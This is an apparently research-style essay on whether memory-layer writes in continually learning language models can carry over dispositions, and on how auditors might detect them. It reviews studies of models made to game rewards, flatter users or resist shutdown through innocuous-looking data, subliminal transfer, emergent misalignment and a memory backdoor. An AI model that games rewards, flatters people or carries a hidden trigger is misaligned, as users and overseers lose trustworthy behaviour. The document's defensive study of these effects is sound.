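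In 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training on documents could change a model's disposition. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large collections of documents about an imaginary Claude, one in which Claude often games its reward and one in which it never does. The documents discuss this behaviour but contain no examples of it. They then continued training several pretrained models on one collection or the other, apparently changing all the weights, and gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat. One task asked for a social media strategy and said it would be judged only on its potential for high engagement, which invites clickbait.

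The largest model in one series cheated on 4.7% of tasks before this training, 9.1% after training on documents about the Claude that cheats, and 3.5% after training on documents about the Claude that doesn't. The rate for a separate model, Haiku, started at 4.1% and rose to 7.2% with the first set of documents or fell to 2.9% with the second. The documents had a stronger effect on the models' private reasoning. The share of Haiku's responses that reasoned about how to maximise reward rose from 0.1% to 4.5%. The cheating documents also made Haiku more likely to tailor its political answers to the user's stated views, although the documents described different kinds of tasks. One of the larger models didn't cheat more after this training, and Hu and colleagues don't know why.

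These documents were fiction, so a gate that checked sources would have rejected them. But a developer could publish accurate test results showing that its model cheats, and newspapers could truthfully report it. The amount of text needed is more reassuring, since most of the change took about 59 million tokens, or very roughly 45 million words, all on one theme. Hu and colleagues also present the work as preliminary.

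They found that realistic post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, removed nearly all of the worst behaviour and weakened the rest. A continual learner may not get the same protection, because its new documents arrive after post-training.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, used training data that looks far more innocent. After training on outdated names of birds, a model sometimes answered as if it were living in the 19th century. Training on harmless biographical questions and answers about a historical figure, none of which was enough to identify the person by itself, could lead a model to take on that person's character in unrelated conversations. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) count six such datasets in Betley's paper, with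 effects that include a pro-Israel slant. They note that the effects do not always appear when someone repeats the training.

A facts-only gate might work better against such data than expected. An old bird name is accurate as history but out of date as an answer, so the gate would have to rewrite it as "In the 19th century, this bird was called such and such". That sentence describes the past, whereas the bare name reads like an answer given at the time. The biographical answers had their effect without naming the person, and a gate that requires a subject for every statement would have to add the name. The model would then learn facts about a named person and have less reason to conclude that it is that person. This explanation is a guess, and no published work appears to have compared the two wordings.

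Freezing the backbone does not prevent this kind of inference. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a 2026 study, put about ten harmless biographical facts into the prompt without changing any weights. Three large open models took on the character to varying degrees, though the method failed with the bird names and two of Betley's other datasets. A model can evidently infer a character from facts without further training, so a memory would only have to supply the facts. However, the prompt presents all the facts together, while a memory slot supplies a fact only when something in the text matches it. In a conversation about gardening, the model would probably read few of the slots that hold a dead politician's biography.

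### Traits that the text does not show

The main demonstration of such hidden transfer is *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud and colleagues. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed everything except numbers and separators, then trained a student model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than it had before training. The effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model.

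A single training step helps to explain this condition. Let the shared starting parameters be $\theta_0$, and let the teacher differ from them by a small change $\Delta$. On a given text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, it moves by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$. How far this points in the teacher's direction is

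$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^{\top} J \Delta = \eta \,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

so the step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. Two models with different starting points respond differently to their parameters, and the guarantee disappears. The calculation is a simplification, since real students learn from sampled words and not from the teacher's full outputs.

A continual learner easily meets the condition, because thousands of copies of a model may share a backbone and differ only in their slots, and some will learn from text that others wrote. $\Delta$ is then a change to slots, and a training step by a student allowed to train all its slots will, if anything, move them closer to the teacher's. But if the model processes a text without reading any of the slots in which the two copies differ, $J\Delta$ is exactly zero and the text passes on nothing by this mechanism,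 a protection that ordinary weights don't offer.

The gate can introduce the same problem. If the model itself rewrites incoming documents as plain statements, the teacher producing the text has the same starting point as the student. This also applies to EngramEdit's paraphrases. Using an unrelated model to rewrite or paraphrase text would be a simple precaution.

Filtering the text is less reliable. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) told a model that it loved snails, asked it for lists of numbers, and then banned one kind of output after another. With all digits banned, the model wrote "Snail". With the name banned, it wrote "snai", and with the first three letters banned, it wrote "snill" and "snoo". In ordinary number lists, banning the fourteen features that most clearly revealed two teacher models' favourite animals reduced what student models learned to about a quarter of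 its previous level. The visible differences between the lists were still 81% as large as before, so they were a poor guide to how much of the preference would pass to the students.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to memory layers, because the effect depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights. With LoRA, the effect was strongest at an intermediate adapter size. A student trained on lists from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers at that size, but in only 10.3% at the largest size, close to the 8.9% of an untrained model.

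The effect also depended on the prompt using the same words in training and in use. After training on prompts that began by telling it that it was ChatGPT, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers when given the same introduction, but in about 1% when the introduction called it Qwen. Nief and colleagues traced the preference mostly to the feed-forward layers in the first half of the network, at the positions of the model's name. Switching the adapter on only at those positions restored most of the effect.

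An n-gram memory could reproduce this effect almost exactly, because it adds a stored vector at particular words. The model would read the rows for "You are Qwen" at the start of every conversation with that introduction. If a developer includes the introduction in the training batches but uses web pages as the background corpus, a slot-selection rule would select those rows for training, because they are common in the batch and rare in the web pages. The developer should therefore train on bare statements, without the introduction or the markers that divide a chat into turns. Nief and colleagues found that the effect also vanished when they left the chat markers out of both training and testing.

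Ordinary-looking questions and answers can have side effects that readers can't predict, just as lists of numbers can. Ye and colleagues searched automatically for sets of about 150 questions and answers that would change a small model's behaviour in some unrelated way, and found 6,575, covering behaviours such as resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. One set contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, and the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. All the searches used LoRA, and many of the effects were modest. When they trained five other models on the sets, also with LoRA, 72% of the sets had their effect on all five.

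In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read 64 of the sets correctly named a behaviour that the set induced, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A frontier language model was right in 86%. A person reviewing flagged writes would apparently help little against such data, though a language model might help more. But these sets contain whole replies that a search selected for their effects. A gate that kept only the facts would discard much of the wording and tone that may carry those effects.

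### Emergent misalignment and how far it spreads

The training data in these experiments usually looks harmless, whereas emergent misalignment normally starts with plainly bad data. In the first demonstration, researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model then told some users to electrocute themselves. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) count misbehaviour as emergent misalignment only if it appears outside the subject of the training data and isn't just a loss of ability. A good gate should reject insecure code and false medical advice, so this research matters here mainly for what it shows about how training on a narrow subject affects behaviour on others.

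In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models with LoRA on chemistry answers from a public question site. Even the highest-voted answers, most of which are presumably correct, caused some broad misalignment, and the lowest-voted ones caused more. Part of this effect may be ordinary forgetting of safety training, which harmless data can also cause.

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting, but the models carried the behaviour over to settings where it was wrong. The rate of misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. A facts-only gate would have kept out many of the examples because they taught conduct rather than facts, but a gate that checked each example separately for good behaviour would have let them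 through.

Researchers disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as the model acquiring a character that shows in many situations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how similar each prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal state. The closer the prompt, the worse the trained model's answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. Models that they simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Misalignment also fell by about half on average when they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content.

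If Li and colleagues are right, trained-key memory layers should limit the damage fairly well, because the model will mostly read other slots when a prompt is far from the training data. If training instead gives the model a new character, a few slots read in every conversation might be enough to express it. Orgad and colleagues' finding that the wider misbehaviour depends on a small, shared set of weights fits the second possibility at least as well as the first.

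Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the spread itself. They trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and tested them on others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of bad answers on the trained subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another, the results lay close to a line

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

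where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope $\beta$ says how strongly the other subject follows the trained one. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave nearly the same slopes, so for this kind of spread, unlike subliminal learning, the choice between them hardly mattered.

The choice of layers affected how far unsafe behaviour spread. When unsafe medical training changed only the first three layers, the slope for home-repair questions was 0.63, and when it changed only the last three, the slope was 0.37. Suppose a model gives unsafe repair advice 16% of the time when half its medical advice is unsafe. If the unsafe share of its medical advice rises to 84%, the unsafe share of its repair advice rises to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. A memory layer near the end of the network might therefore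 spread unsafe behaviour less. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers the training changed, which is discouraging for a model that learns from its users, since users tend to reward flattery.

Earlier harmless training can also affect how far a later lesson spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) first trained models to behave in a special role as they normally would on ordinary web text, then taught them to cheat in that role. In one case, the measure of how far the cheating stayed confined to the role fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. A developer who tests each write separately would miss this kind of interaction.

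*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more brittle than earlier work suggests. Much of the near-instant cure that a few good examples seemed to produce in misaligned models came from a difference in answer length. Brittleness does not make the effect easier to test for, though. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), some common remedies leave models that show 0% misalignment on standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data. A memory write that acts only when its slots match could easily escape standard tests in the same way.

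Bad conduct may also change a model's beliefs, just as beliefs can change conduct. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that training a model to play a character mostly left its internal representation of what is true intact, but emergent misalignment shifted that representation well beyond the subject of the training. If this holds for memory layers, a developer can't fully protect the facts in a model without also protecting its dispositions.

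### Would sparse writes stop the spread?

The best reason for thinking so comes from how ordinary weights store a new habit. Kim and Choi also trained models on questions about their favourite animal, and found that this built something like a key-value memory in the late feed-forward layers. The key was the context of the favourite-animal question, but every other context matched it slightly. As a result, the first piece of the animal's name became thousands of times as likely in a sentence about a feared animal, and about 15 times as likely after "The capital of France is". A memory layer that keeps only the best-matching slots would exclude such weak matches.

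This protection fails for any changed slot that the model reads in nearly every context. Slot-selection rules are meant to avoid such slots, but if they use web text as the background, they may miss slots that the model reads often only in conversations. Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning also don't predict what slot training would do, because the two methods spread unsafe advice about equally but differ completely in subliminal learning.

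As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated any of these studies on memory layers. A decisive experiment would take one assistant with memory layers and train copies of it by full fine-tuning, by LoRA, and by writing to selected slots, once with web text as the background and once with assistant conversations added. All the copies would have to learn the material equally well, because a method that learns less will naturally spread less. The training sets could be:

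- accurate biographical facts about one person, worded in one version as answers that never name the person and in the other as statements that do;
- accurate reports of AI systems cheating in tests, and an equal amount of accurate reporting on AI systems that behaved well;
- number lists from a copy of the same model with an added preference, and from an unrelated model with the same preference;
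- bad medical advice, to confirm that the set-up can produce broad misbehaviour at all;
- neutral facts, for comparison.

The experiment need not be large, since Ye and colleagues found side effects in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The experimenters could use the 3,202 test questions that Domingues and colleagues assembled on eight kinds of misbehaviour, asking each one with and without cues from the training data. They should also log which changed slots the model reads in each conversation, since any real change in the slot-trained copies' behaviour must come from reading at least one of them.

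There would be some reason to trust sparse writing if true biographies and true reports about cheating changed the slot-trained copies no more than neutral facts did, while full fine-tuning on the same text clearly changed behaviour. If the slot-trained copies changed as much as the fully fine-tuned ones, even a perfect fact-checker at the gate would not be enough. Each condition would need several training runs, because many of these effects appear in some runs and not in others, even when the training is the same.

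## What does inspecting the written slots show?

If accurate text can change a model's behaviour, a developer needs some way to check what training put into the slots. Sparse writing makes this easier than after ordinary fine-tuning. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their whole model, each step could change roughly 494 million parameters. A step of their sparse training changed only 512 slots in each memory layer, so an auditor could list every changed slot, though working out what each one does is much harder.

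### Keeping a write log

Suppose a model learns from a staff page that Alex now works at Lab N. For one of the slots that changed, a minimal log entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | Memory layer 2, slot 8,213 | Finding the slot again |
| Change in value | A list of about 900 numbers | Undoing the write or studying it |
| Distance from the value at release | 0.11 | Noticing drift over many writes |
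| Source | Lab N's staff page and the sentences used in training | Tracing a bad lesson to a document |
| Time and table version | 3 December, version 1,207 | Reconstructing the model that a user met |
| Selection score and background reads | 0.035, in 2 of 1,000 batches | Checking why the rule chose this slot |
| Reads since the write | 310 conversations | Finding users it may have affected |

Such a log takes up little space. In Lin's fact-learning experiment, a write changed 500 slots of 1,024 numbers each, which is about a megabyte at two bytes per number. The whole table is about two gigabytes, so the log would outgrow it only after about 2,000 writes.

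The source field is exact only if each training step uses one source, as in Lin's single-fact batches, and the optimizer carries nothing over from earlier steps, as in plain stochastic gradient descent but not AdamW.

Two of the n-gram projects already store something close to a log. Li keeps a small table of row numbers and values for each user, with about 16 rows per fact, or 88 kilobytes for 100 facts. EngramEdit also stores its changes separately, but the vector for each n-gram is a running total, so if two edits change the same n-gram, an auditor can't tell how much each contributed. A proper log would have a separate entry for each edit.

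The auditor also needs to know which texts make the model read the changed slots. Except in n-gram memory, this requires running the texts through the model. One run is enough for a model like Lin's, because its only memory layer computes queries from the output of the frozen blocks below it and compares them with frozen keys, so no write can change which slots the model reads for a given text. With several memory layers, a write to a lower layer can change the queries in the layers above, so the auditor would have to run the texts again.

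### How many slots hold one fact

A model that learns a fact by changing slot values can use that fact to answer a question only if it reads at least one of the changed slots while processing the question. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for the slots that the model reads both for a TriviaQA question and for every paraphrase of its answer in the training batch. They call these the core set, which typically contained 100 to 500 slots.

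The model could answer after training fewer slots than the core set contained. For a question about the length of the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban, the core set had 477 slots, but training 25 was enough. For the name of the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp*, the figures were 169 and 25, and for the first American-born winner of golf's British Open, 193 and 100. The smallest slot budget that Lin and colleagues list for their main comparison is 25, so even fewer might have worked in the first two cases.

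The TF-IDF rule picks slots without seeing the question, yet the slots it picked mostly matched the core set, often at the edges of names. Lin and colleagues judged this by eye from a few examples. The core set probably also includes slots that don't belong to the fact, since any slot the model reads for nearly every sentence would be in it.

The arithmetic of training helps to explain why a fact spreads over many slots. Let $s_{i,t}$ be the weight of slot $i$ at position $t$ in the text, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the memory's output there. One step of size $\eta$ changes the slot's value by

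$$\Delta V_i = -\eta \sum_t s_{i,t}\, g_t$$

Slots that the model reads at the same positions with similar weights receive nearly the same change, so the table ends up with many near-copies of the same update. A slot that the model reads at several positions receives a combination of the changes that would have helped at each one, and later batches add further combined changes to it.

One slot therefore can't be read as one fact. A fact is spread over many slots, a slot may hold parts of many facts, and those parts may not make sense on their own. Suppose that after many steps, one slot has changed by $u + w$ and another by $u - w$. When the model processes a text that gives both slots equal weight, the $w$ terms cancel and leave only $u$, which may be exactly what the fact requires. On a text that uses only the first slot, the model also receives $w$, whose effect never appeared on the training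 sentences.

Even a perfect record of the source of each slot's content would not remove this difficulty. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a memory that writes to its slots while it reads a text, so researchers can trace each slot to the token behind its latest write. In a test that hid a six-digit number in a long text, most of the slots the model read contained the right token, but some did not. The model got the number right by combining 16 slots from two layers.

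### Listing the texts that read a slot

One way to interpret a slot is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) did this for ordinary feed-forward layers, treating each row of the first matrix as a key. Experts found at least one recognisable pattern for every key they examined, and 3.6 on average. In the lower nine of the model's 16 layers, the texts for a key mostly shared wording, such as the same last word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a subject.

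Later work supports reading these layers directly. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with sparse autoencoders, a popular alternative in which researchers train a second network to split a model's internal states into readable features. *MemoryLLM* (2026), unrelated to the system of the same name that Bennett and colleagues used, reports that tokens with similar meanings activate similar keys in all 24 layers of a one-billion-parameter model.

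If trained-key memory layers behave similarly, an auditor should expect each slot to respond to several patterns, and a write about cardiologists to affect how the model handles some texts about surgeons. Listing the texts that activate a slot shows when it is active without establishing its effect on the model. If every text listed for a slot contains a user's complaint, the slot might help the model to recognise complaints, to apologise or to give in. Collecting only the strongest activations can also miss a rarer but more important use.

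### Projecting a change onto the vocabulary

To see what a slot does, an auditor can try to translate its value into words. In its last step, a language model compares its internal state with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the best matches become the likeliest next tokens. The auditor makes the same comparison for the change in a slot:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\, \Delta V_i$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix of token vectors. A change to an Engram row first has to pass through the module's own matrix $W_V$. In Meta's gated layers, the result also depends on the input.

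Li's measurements suggest that this method leaves most of a written value unexplained. Li calculated the cosine between what a written row encodes and the vector for the intended answer. A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The cosine was 0.59 for rows computed directly with a formula, but only 0.16 to 0.18 for rows adjusted by training, even though the trained rows recalled the facts better.

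With a cosine of 0.17, the direction of the intended word accounts for about 3% of the vector's squared length. The word may still rank near the top of the auditor's list, since two random vectors of this model's width typically have a cosine of about 0.03. But finding "Vasquez" at the top would explain only a small part of what training wrote. The rest presumably helps later layers produce the name, though the projection can't confirm this.

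The method should work best near the end of the network. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has its Engram modules in blocks 2 and 15. A vector that enters at block 2 passes through nearly the whole model before it affects the predicted word. Cheng and colleagues found, though, that Engram brought a model's early internal states closer to its final prediction, which might help a little.

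Some dispositions would be easier to see this way than others. A slot that makes a model flatter people might promote "Great" or "Absolutely" at the start of a reply, but a slot that makes it slightly more likely to believe users who claim to be security professionals may not promote any particular word.

A decoder trained on examples of changed parameters can reveal more than a fixed projection. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed single facts in four models with ROME, which edits one feed-forward matrix. They then trained the rest of that layer to make the model name the new answer when given only the changed matrix and a fixed, meaningless input. After training on 600 edits, the model named the new answer for 91 to 99% of edits not used in training, and for at least 87% of edits involving kinds of facts absent from training.

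Youssef and colleagues attribute this success mainly to ROME making the new answer excessively likely. A memory write that spreads a fact over many slots may be less conspicuous. But an auditor with a write log knows exactly what changed, whereas Youssef and colleagues worked without the original matrix. Someone could train a similar decoder on writes that carry known dispositions, but it would need many examples and might detect only the kinds in its training data.

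### Comparing the model before and after training

An auditor can also compare the whole model's internal states before and after training instead of inspecting the slots. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) tested this on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts, six showed emergent misalignment, six played a word-guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

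They ran each model and its original version on the same $N$ = 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_n)\big)$$

Here $h_j(x_n)$ is the internal state at token $j$ of text $x_n$. They translated this average into words and added it to the model's internal state while the model answered everyday requests. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When they asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the added vector made it write about doubling one's returns.

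Minder and colleagues then gave these clues to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With the clues and five test prompts, it identified at least the general subject or behaviour for 91% of the models. Without the clues, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It gave a detailed and largely correct account for 30% of the models with the clues and 1% without them. For the misaligned models, the clues alone revealed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of six cases.

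The traces seem to come from overfitting. All the examples in a narrow training set share a theme, so a model can lower its training loss by representing that theme constantly. The traces shrank when Minder and colleagues mixed in even a tenth as much unrelated text. When they mixed in an equal amount, GPT-5's average grades were no better than those for naming the general subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A continual learner that takes in varied material may therefore be harder to read than these test models.

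Nobody seems to have run this test on memory layers, and it would need changes first. A selection rule that uses web text as its background picks slots the model seldom reads when processing web text, so a comparison on random web pages could miss a write that clearly changes the model's behaviour in conversation. The auditor should instead use the log to find texts on which the model does read the changed slots, and average over those. A clear difference on random web pages would still show that the rule had let through a change to widely read slots.

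Li made a comparison of this kind to check that a write changes the internal state only at the trigger phrase. A LoRA trained on the same fact changed the state at every position and in every layer. But the trigger phrase apparently came at the end of each test sentence. In a longer conversation, attention can carry the change from that position to everything the model writes afterwards.

### Readable addresses in n-gram memory

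Addresses in n-gram memory are made of words, so an auditor can read them, unlike trained keys. In EngramEdit's separate store, each changed entry belongs to an exact phrase such as "of Alex". In DeepSeek's hashed tables, many phrases share each row, so a row doesn't identify a single phrase. Merging similar tokens leaves a vocabulary of about 98,600, which allows 9.7 billion two-token phrases. With 16 million rows in a table, that is about 600 possible phrases per row, although most never occur in real text.

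Two different phrases will hardly ever share their rows in all eight tables. An auditor who sees that eight rows changed together can therefore hash every phrase in the training document and find the one that matches those rows.

The stored vectors are no easier to read than those in a trained-key layer. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *FactorEngram* that one vector must cover every meaning of a phrase. "The bank" may mean a business or the side of a river, but Engram's gate can only strengthen or weaken the whole vector. The gates can also be hard to interpret. The 27-billion-parameter model of Cheng and colleagues computes eight gate values for each token. Not all of them follow a recognisable pattern, and the published examples show the clearest ones.

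Yang and colleagues redesigned the memory so that each phrase has a set of weights on a shared dictionary of vectors, with a separate gate for each weight. Training pushes most of the weights towards zero, so an auditor could examine a few parts per phrase instead of one blended vector. The dictionary vectors have no labels, though, so someone would still have to work out what each one represents. With a one-billion-parameter backbone, this version averaged 55.80% on a set of standard tests, compared with 55.81% for Engram, so a memory with separable parts need not perform worse.

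### Which questions read changed entries

Cai and colleagues could sort test questions by the changed n-grams they contain because the addresses are readable. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, 9,253 n-grams had changed. About 98% of the paraphrases not used in editing contained at least one n-gram changed for the fact being tested, and the edit worked for 97 to 99% of those. The remaining 2% accounted for half of the failures.

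Cai and colleagues also tested questions about other facts, whose answers should have stayed the same. Before editing, the model ranked the right answer first on 17,534 of these questions. After editing, it got 567 of them wrong (3.2%). In 92% of these new errors, the question contained a changed n-gram, usually from an unrelated edit. The other 44 questions contained no changed n-gram, so the edits should not have affected them. Cai and colleagues suggest that small rounding differences between runs changed the result where answers were nearly tied.

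A shared n-gram is riskier than the overall error rate suggests. Those 44 errors were 0.28% of the questions without a changed n-gram, so there must have been nearly 16,000 such questions. That leaves roughly 1,800 questions with a changed n-gram, and more than a quarter of them (523) went wrong. An auditor could check only these questions, about a tenth of the total, and still find almost all the new errors. A test set that rarely touches changed entries will therefore make a write look safer than it is.

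Shared n-grams also predicted which edits would fail. After 5,000 edits, only 285 of the 22,778 changed n-grams served more than one edited fact, and they affected 433 facts. Of the 49 edits that failed on their own prompts, 48 were among those 433. The failure rate was about 11% for facts that shared an n-gram and 0.02% for the rest. A log that lists the sources for each slot would flag these conflicts automatically. However, these errors are all about facts, and shared entries may not predict changes in conduct as well.

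### Looking for dispositions in the slots

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an inspection of memory-layer slots for dispositions. Lin et al., Li et al. and Cai et al. all studied how slots store facts. So there is no known example of what flattery or a weakened refusal looks like in a slot's value, and no measurement of how often an auditor would miss one. A developer could compare each change to a slot with the persona vectors used to screen training data, but would miss the same things that screening misses.

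A slot that the model reads on many unrelated inputs is worth inspecting, because a broad habit would depend on such slots. But a change to one may be harmless. For example, training on a batch of short factual statements may change a widely read slot so that the model predicts a full stop sooner. The change may also be too small to matter, or the gate may suppress it in most contexts. An auditor who treated every widely read slot as a threat would spend most of the time on harmless changes, such as those affecting punctuation.

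A slot that responds to a single name could hold an attitude to that person or company, even though it looks much safer because facts about them should be stored there. Suppose Lab N's own website supplies a hundred accurate statements about its awards, and the model becomes reluctant to criticise the lab. The log would show small changes to a few slots, all at the words "Lab N" and all from an approved source. It would look much the same if the model had learned only the lab's address.

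## Does switching off written slots reveal a change in behaviour?

Slot ablation might show whether the model learned an address from Lab N's website or learned to avoid criticising the lab. Inspecting the slots for "Lab N" would not show this. An auditor can put the old values back into those slots, ask the model to criticise the lab, and compare its answers with those it gave before the values were restored.

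### Four measurements

The auditor runs the same test prompts on four versions of the model:

1. the released model, before any writes;
2. the current model, with all its writes;
3. the current model with the suspect slots back at their release values;
4. the current model with an equal number of other written slots back at their release values.

The first two show whether the behaviour changed, and the third whether the suspect slots are responsible. The fourth is a control. Undoing any fifty slots removes some learning and may shift a few answers, so the suspect slots matter only if restoring them does more than restoring others. With made-up refusal rates for dangerous requests, the results might look like this:

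| Released | All writes | Suspects restored | Others restored | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 95% | 90% | The suspect slots carry the change |
| 95% | 90% | 90% | 90% | Other slots carry it, alone or as spare copies |
| 95% | 90% | 92% | 92% | Many slots contribute a little each |
| 95% | 90% | 95% | 95% | The change needs both groups of slots |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 95% | The suspect slots offset a change made by other writes |
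| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | Nothing changed, or the prompts never trigger the change |

The fifth row is a reason to run all four measurements even when the first two agree.

The control slots' values should have moved about as far as those of the suspect slots, and the test prompts should read both about equally often. A slot that no test prompt reads can't affect the result, so a control set made of such slots would show no effect whatever the suspect slots did. Several random control sets are better than one, since a single set might include a slot that matters.

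### Why old values make a better baseline than zero

The simplest way to switch off a slot is to set its value to zero, but most slots held something before the write. Suppose training moved one number in a slot from 4 to 4.5. Zeroing it removes the 4 that came from pre-training as well as the 0.5 that came from the write, so either loss could cause a change in behaviour. Restoring the number to 4 removes only the write.

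Zero isn't a neutral value either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of the parts of language models that perform particular tasks, notes that there is no reason to expect a part's resting state to be zero. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that zeroing typically puts a network into a state it never encountered in training, the same problem that weakened DeepSeek's test of suppressing Engram. Ordinary experiments have no real baseline, so researchers often use a part's average output instead, or its output on some other input. An auditor of written slots does have a real baseline, because restoring every written slot to its original value brings back exactly the model that the developer tested.

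Restoring only some of the slots is a less clean test, because it leaves the model with a mixture of old and new values that it was never trained with. Where parts of two changes cancel each other, restoring one slot removes that cancellation, and the model may then behave in a way that neither the released nor the current version does. Restoring all the slots that one document changed, as a group, makes this less likely.

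Swapping the rows takes almost no time. Li's server for personalised models does it for every request. It saves the original rows, which takes about 2 milliseconds, writes in the user's rows, computes the answer and puts the originals back. Nearly all the work in an ablation test is generating and grading the answers.

### Switching off EngramEdit's changes

Cai and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on their model after 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits had changed 9,253 n-gram vectors. They tested the edited model on the 2,000 prompts used for editing and 4,000 new paraphrases. It scored the new answer higher than the old one on 5,850 of these 6,000 prompts.

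For each fact, they switched off the changes made for that fact and left the original vectors in place. This involved 4.7 changes on average. The model went back to favouring the old answer on 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts, or 89%. Switching off all 9,253 changes had almost the same effect. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen changes for other facts, matched for n-gram length, caused no failures.

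The model probably didn't need the edit on the other 622 prompts, 10.6% of the total. Before any editing, it already preferred the new answer on 9.5% of the editing prompts and 11.2% of the paraphrases, which also averages 10.6%. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the new facts were also stored somewhere else.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the random changes for size or for how common the n-grams are, and they drew the random set only once. A more basic weakness is that a change acts only when its n-gram appears in the text. The n-grams for about five changes drawn from more than 9,000 will hardly ever appear in a given prompt, so switching those changes off was almost certain to cause no failures. A harder control would switch off changes for other facts whose n-grams do appear in the prompt. The main result still holds, because the comparison with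 switching off everything already shows that a handful of changes accounts for nearly all the effect.

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Engram Injection* with a frozen 3-billion-parameter model that keeps new facts in small add-on adapters. Removing the adapters for one group of facts cut recall of those facts from 98% to 1%, while recall of the others stayed at 97%. The adapters share no parameters, so removing one cannot damage another, whereas switching off slots in a shared table could affect other facts.

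Both experiments tested recall of facts, not dispositions. A fact is easy to test by ablation because the developer knows which question to ask and which slots the edit changed. An auditor looking for a drift in character may know neither. The closest test of behaviour is in *BADENGRAM*, where restoring the original memory values nearly eliminated a conditional behaviour. But the researchers had designed that attack themselves, so they knew what to look for and when it would appear.

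Results from ordinary weights suggest that dispositions can be harder to remove. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a small set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's internal state that carried emergent misalignment. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking an equal number of random directions changed nothing. But three different edits to the finished model's weights left the disposition in place. In the clearest case, about 97% of what carried the misalignment formed again inside the directions that the edit had cleared. Restoring only the slots that seem responsible might fail in the same way, but restoring every written slot cannot, because it returns the model to a known state.

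### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the released model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and the auditor wants to notice a fall to 94%. One more dangerous answer per hundred requests adds up to a lot of dangerous answers in a widely used assistant, but it is hard to tell from chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a general formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. If each version answers its own set of prompts, once each, it becomes

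$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two refusal rates. A 5% risk of a false alarm makes $z_{\alpha/2}$ equal to 1.96, and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall makes $z_\beta$ equal to 0.84. This gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475 + 0.0564)}{0.01^2} \approx 8{,}155$$

prompts in each condition, or about 32,600 answers for all four. Detecting a fall to 90% would take only about 430 prompts per condition, because the number needed shrinks with the square of the difference.

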